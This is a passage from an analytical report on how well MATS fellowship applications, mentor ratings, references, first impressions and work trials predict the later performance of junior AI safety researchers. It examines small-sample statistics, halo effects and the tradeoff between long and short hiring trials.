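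After adjustment, all three values are below 25%, so the summary is right about the size of the effect even though it doesn't match the reported figures. The eighth cohort gives the best evidence that applications predict anything, since random predictors would fit as well as the real ones less than 1% of the time. In the ninth cohort, they would do so about 10% of the time. In the seventh, the real predictors fit slightly worse than random ones would on average.

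The sample sizes are also uncertain. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, which summarises the same results, gives 37 fellows for the seventh cohort and 58 for the eighth. With those numbers, the adjusted R² values would be −0.07 and 0.22, so the conclusion would be the same.

A simpler formula using only the four reviewers' scores gives steadier results. Its R² was 0.161 among 86 fellows in the eighth cohort and 0.183 among 59 in the ninth, and the adjusted R² is about 0.12 in both. If scores and ratings form bell curves, a selector using a formula with an R² of 0.12 would pick the higher-rated fellow from a random pair about 61% of the time.

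The three skill counts that a language model extracted from applications had an adjusted R² of only about 0.01 in each cohort. The comparison suggests that listing what an applicant has done is much less useful than judging how well they did it. It doesn't show that people judge applications better than AI models do, because the counts were a simplified version of the tenth cohort's scoring system.

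### Publication record as the steadiest signal

According to the overview, the reviewers' score for publication record was the most consistent signal across cohorts, but only the eighth and ninth cohorts had that score. The report on mentors' ratings concludes that no feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts it studied.

The other support comes from MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, which tried to predict whether fellows would have a publication after the programme. The AUCs ranged from 0.72 to 0.78 in four cohorts, and publication record contributed most in the two cohorts with data on it. But each cohort's analysis included only 21 to 87 people and again tested the formula on the same people used to create it. A rough calculation suggests that an ordinary regression with five to nine random predictors would have produced AUCs of about 0.7 to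 0.9 in groups of these sizes, so the reported AUCs are not good evidence that the applications predicted publication.

The score is still worth keeping because past output predicts later output in many other fields, but its value probably depends on the kind of work a mentor wants. Someone who has published three papers has shown that they can finish a paper, but not that they can build reliable monitoring software or find an error in another team's experiment.

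### What mentors' ratings measure

Mentors rated fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the programme's mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in these ratings. If the four ratings had been unrelated, it would have accounted for little more than 25%.

The analysis attributes this to the halo effect, in which a good general impression raises a person's ratings on everything. Some fellows may also really be better in all four respects, since knowing more about AI safety should help a person do research on it. Either way, a selector can't reliably use the ratings to tell that one fellow is better at experiments and another at choosing problems.

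Ratings may also vary because mentors have different standards. There were about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so most mentors can have rated only a few people. If half the variation in ratings came from differences between mentors, an R² of 0.12 for the ratings would correspond to 0.24 for the fellows' actual performance. Low R² values therefore don't prove that applications contain little useful information. The R² values could also overstate how informative applications are, because a mentor who was impressed by an application may later rate that fellow more generously.

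Only applicants who got in received ratings, and this range restriction adds to the uncertainty. The application may be much better at identifying people who would struggle than at ranking those who would do well. The analysis suggests using applications to identify people who would struggle, and describes fine ranking within the top fifth as largely guesswork.

The overview also concludes that the quality of fellows was stable from the sixth to the ninth cohort, and that partly centralised review in the ninth made no visible difference. It puts the share of fellows rated at least 8 out of 10 at about 25% to 35% in each cohort, but the detailed figures are 22%, 33%, 25% and 40%. The ninth cohort's share is 14 points higher than the average for the other three, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. Better selection could explain this, but the ninth cohort's mentors may instead have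 rated more generously.

Applicants also supplied references, which MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* examined in the ninth cohort. Fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation averaged 7.65 out of 10 in mentor evaluations, compared with 7.31 for the others. This gap could easily be due to chance, and adding this information to the four reviewers' scores did not improve predictions. The comparison considered only where referees worked, so it doesn't test whether what they wrote was useful.

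### First impressions of newcomers

Experienced researchers often judge newcomers in interviews or at conferences, with much less evidence than a mentor has. Chan (2023) argues in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* that people take these judgements too seriously. Chan, who then worked at the Alignment Research Center, had met people who gave up on the field after one rejection or one discouraging conversation.

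Chan's main argument is that evaluators see very little of a person's work. First-round reviewers for Berkeley's doctoral programme in AI, for example, were expected to spend about ten minutes on each application. Newcomers' research ideas are usually poor but improve with practice, so an interviewer can't easily tell who will develop good judgement. Nerves, the time of day and recent practice on a similar problem can also affect an interview.

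Chan and several colleagues describe their own rejections. Their examples show that rejected people can succeed, but not how often, because they come from people who stayed and did well. A rejection could still be useful evidence about most applicants even if it was wrong about these few.

Chan quotes an anonymous senior researcher who did a rough test of their own first impressions. The researcher listed 60 people who were interested in AI safety but still junior when the researcher first met them, then estimated on a ten-point scale how promising each had seemed at that meeting and how promising they seemed now. The average change was only 0.05 points, so the first impressions were neither too generous nor too harsh overall. The standard deviation of the changes was 1.37 points, which is large given that most ratings were between 5 and 8.

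If both sets of ratings have a standard deviation of s, the variance of the changes is

1.37² = 2s²(1 − r)

where r is the correlation between the first impression and the later view. With a standard deviation of 1.2 points, r would be 0.35. With 1 point, it would be only 0.06. The two people who now seemed most promising had originally seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

These figures probably make first impressions look more accurate than they were. The researcher reconstructed the early ratings from memory, after learning how people had turned out, and may have remembered successful people as more promising than they had seemed. The same person gave both ratings, so they could share biases. One researcher's judgements of 60 people are too little evidence to set a policy, but they support Chan's advice not to treat one meeting as conclusive.

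Longer observation helps but doesn't remove the uncertainty. Beth Barnes, who ran an evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, told Chan that most hiring decisions felt very uncertain even after extended work trials. Barnes mainly wanted to know how fast candidates would improve, but they started with different skills. Their performance also seemed to depend on whether they worked in the office and how much attention Barnes gave them. A fairer trial would give candidates similar support and compare each person's early work with their later work.

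### Having worked with someone

The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 relied most on having worked with a candidate directly, or on a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague. They considered both more informative than credentials, interviews or publications. Many organisations have few senior people who can supervise newcomers, so they want evidence that a new employee can work with little help.

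It is reasonable to expect this approach to work, because colleagues can judge work that is never made public, and referees' ratings predicted papers in Hall and colleagues' study of doctoral students. But the interviews show only how managers choose people, not whether those choices turn out better. They are also a summary of impressions from organisations that MATS selected, and MATS has an interest in the conclusion because its fellowship gives employers this kind of evidence.

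Relying on personal experience can also add to cumulative advantage. If only one of two equally good applicants gets a fellowship with a well-known mentor, employers will later prefer that applicant because of the mentor's recommendation, even if the fellowship taught them nothing. An employer can reduce this effect by offering some paid trials to people without such contacts.

The managers disagreed about how long a trial should be. Some said a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials designed only for hiring, which would let them assess four or five times as many people.

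Shorter trials could identify better researchers even if each one is less accurate. Suppose an organisation can try either two people for three months or eight people for four weeks, and hires the one who does best. If the long trial has a correlation of 0.7 with later performance, the person hired will on average be about 0.4 standard deviations better than the average candidate. If the short trial has a correlation of 0.5, the person hired will be about 0.7 standard deviations better. The short trials would identify better people, on average, as long as their correlation with later performance was above about 0.28. They would also produce less research and teach the candidates less, so a fellowship that exists to train people has more reason to keep the longer format than an employer with one post to fill.
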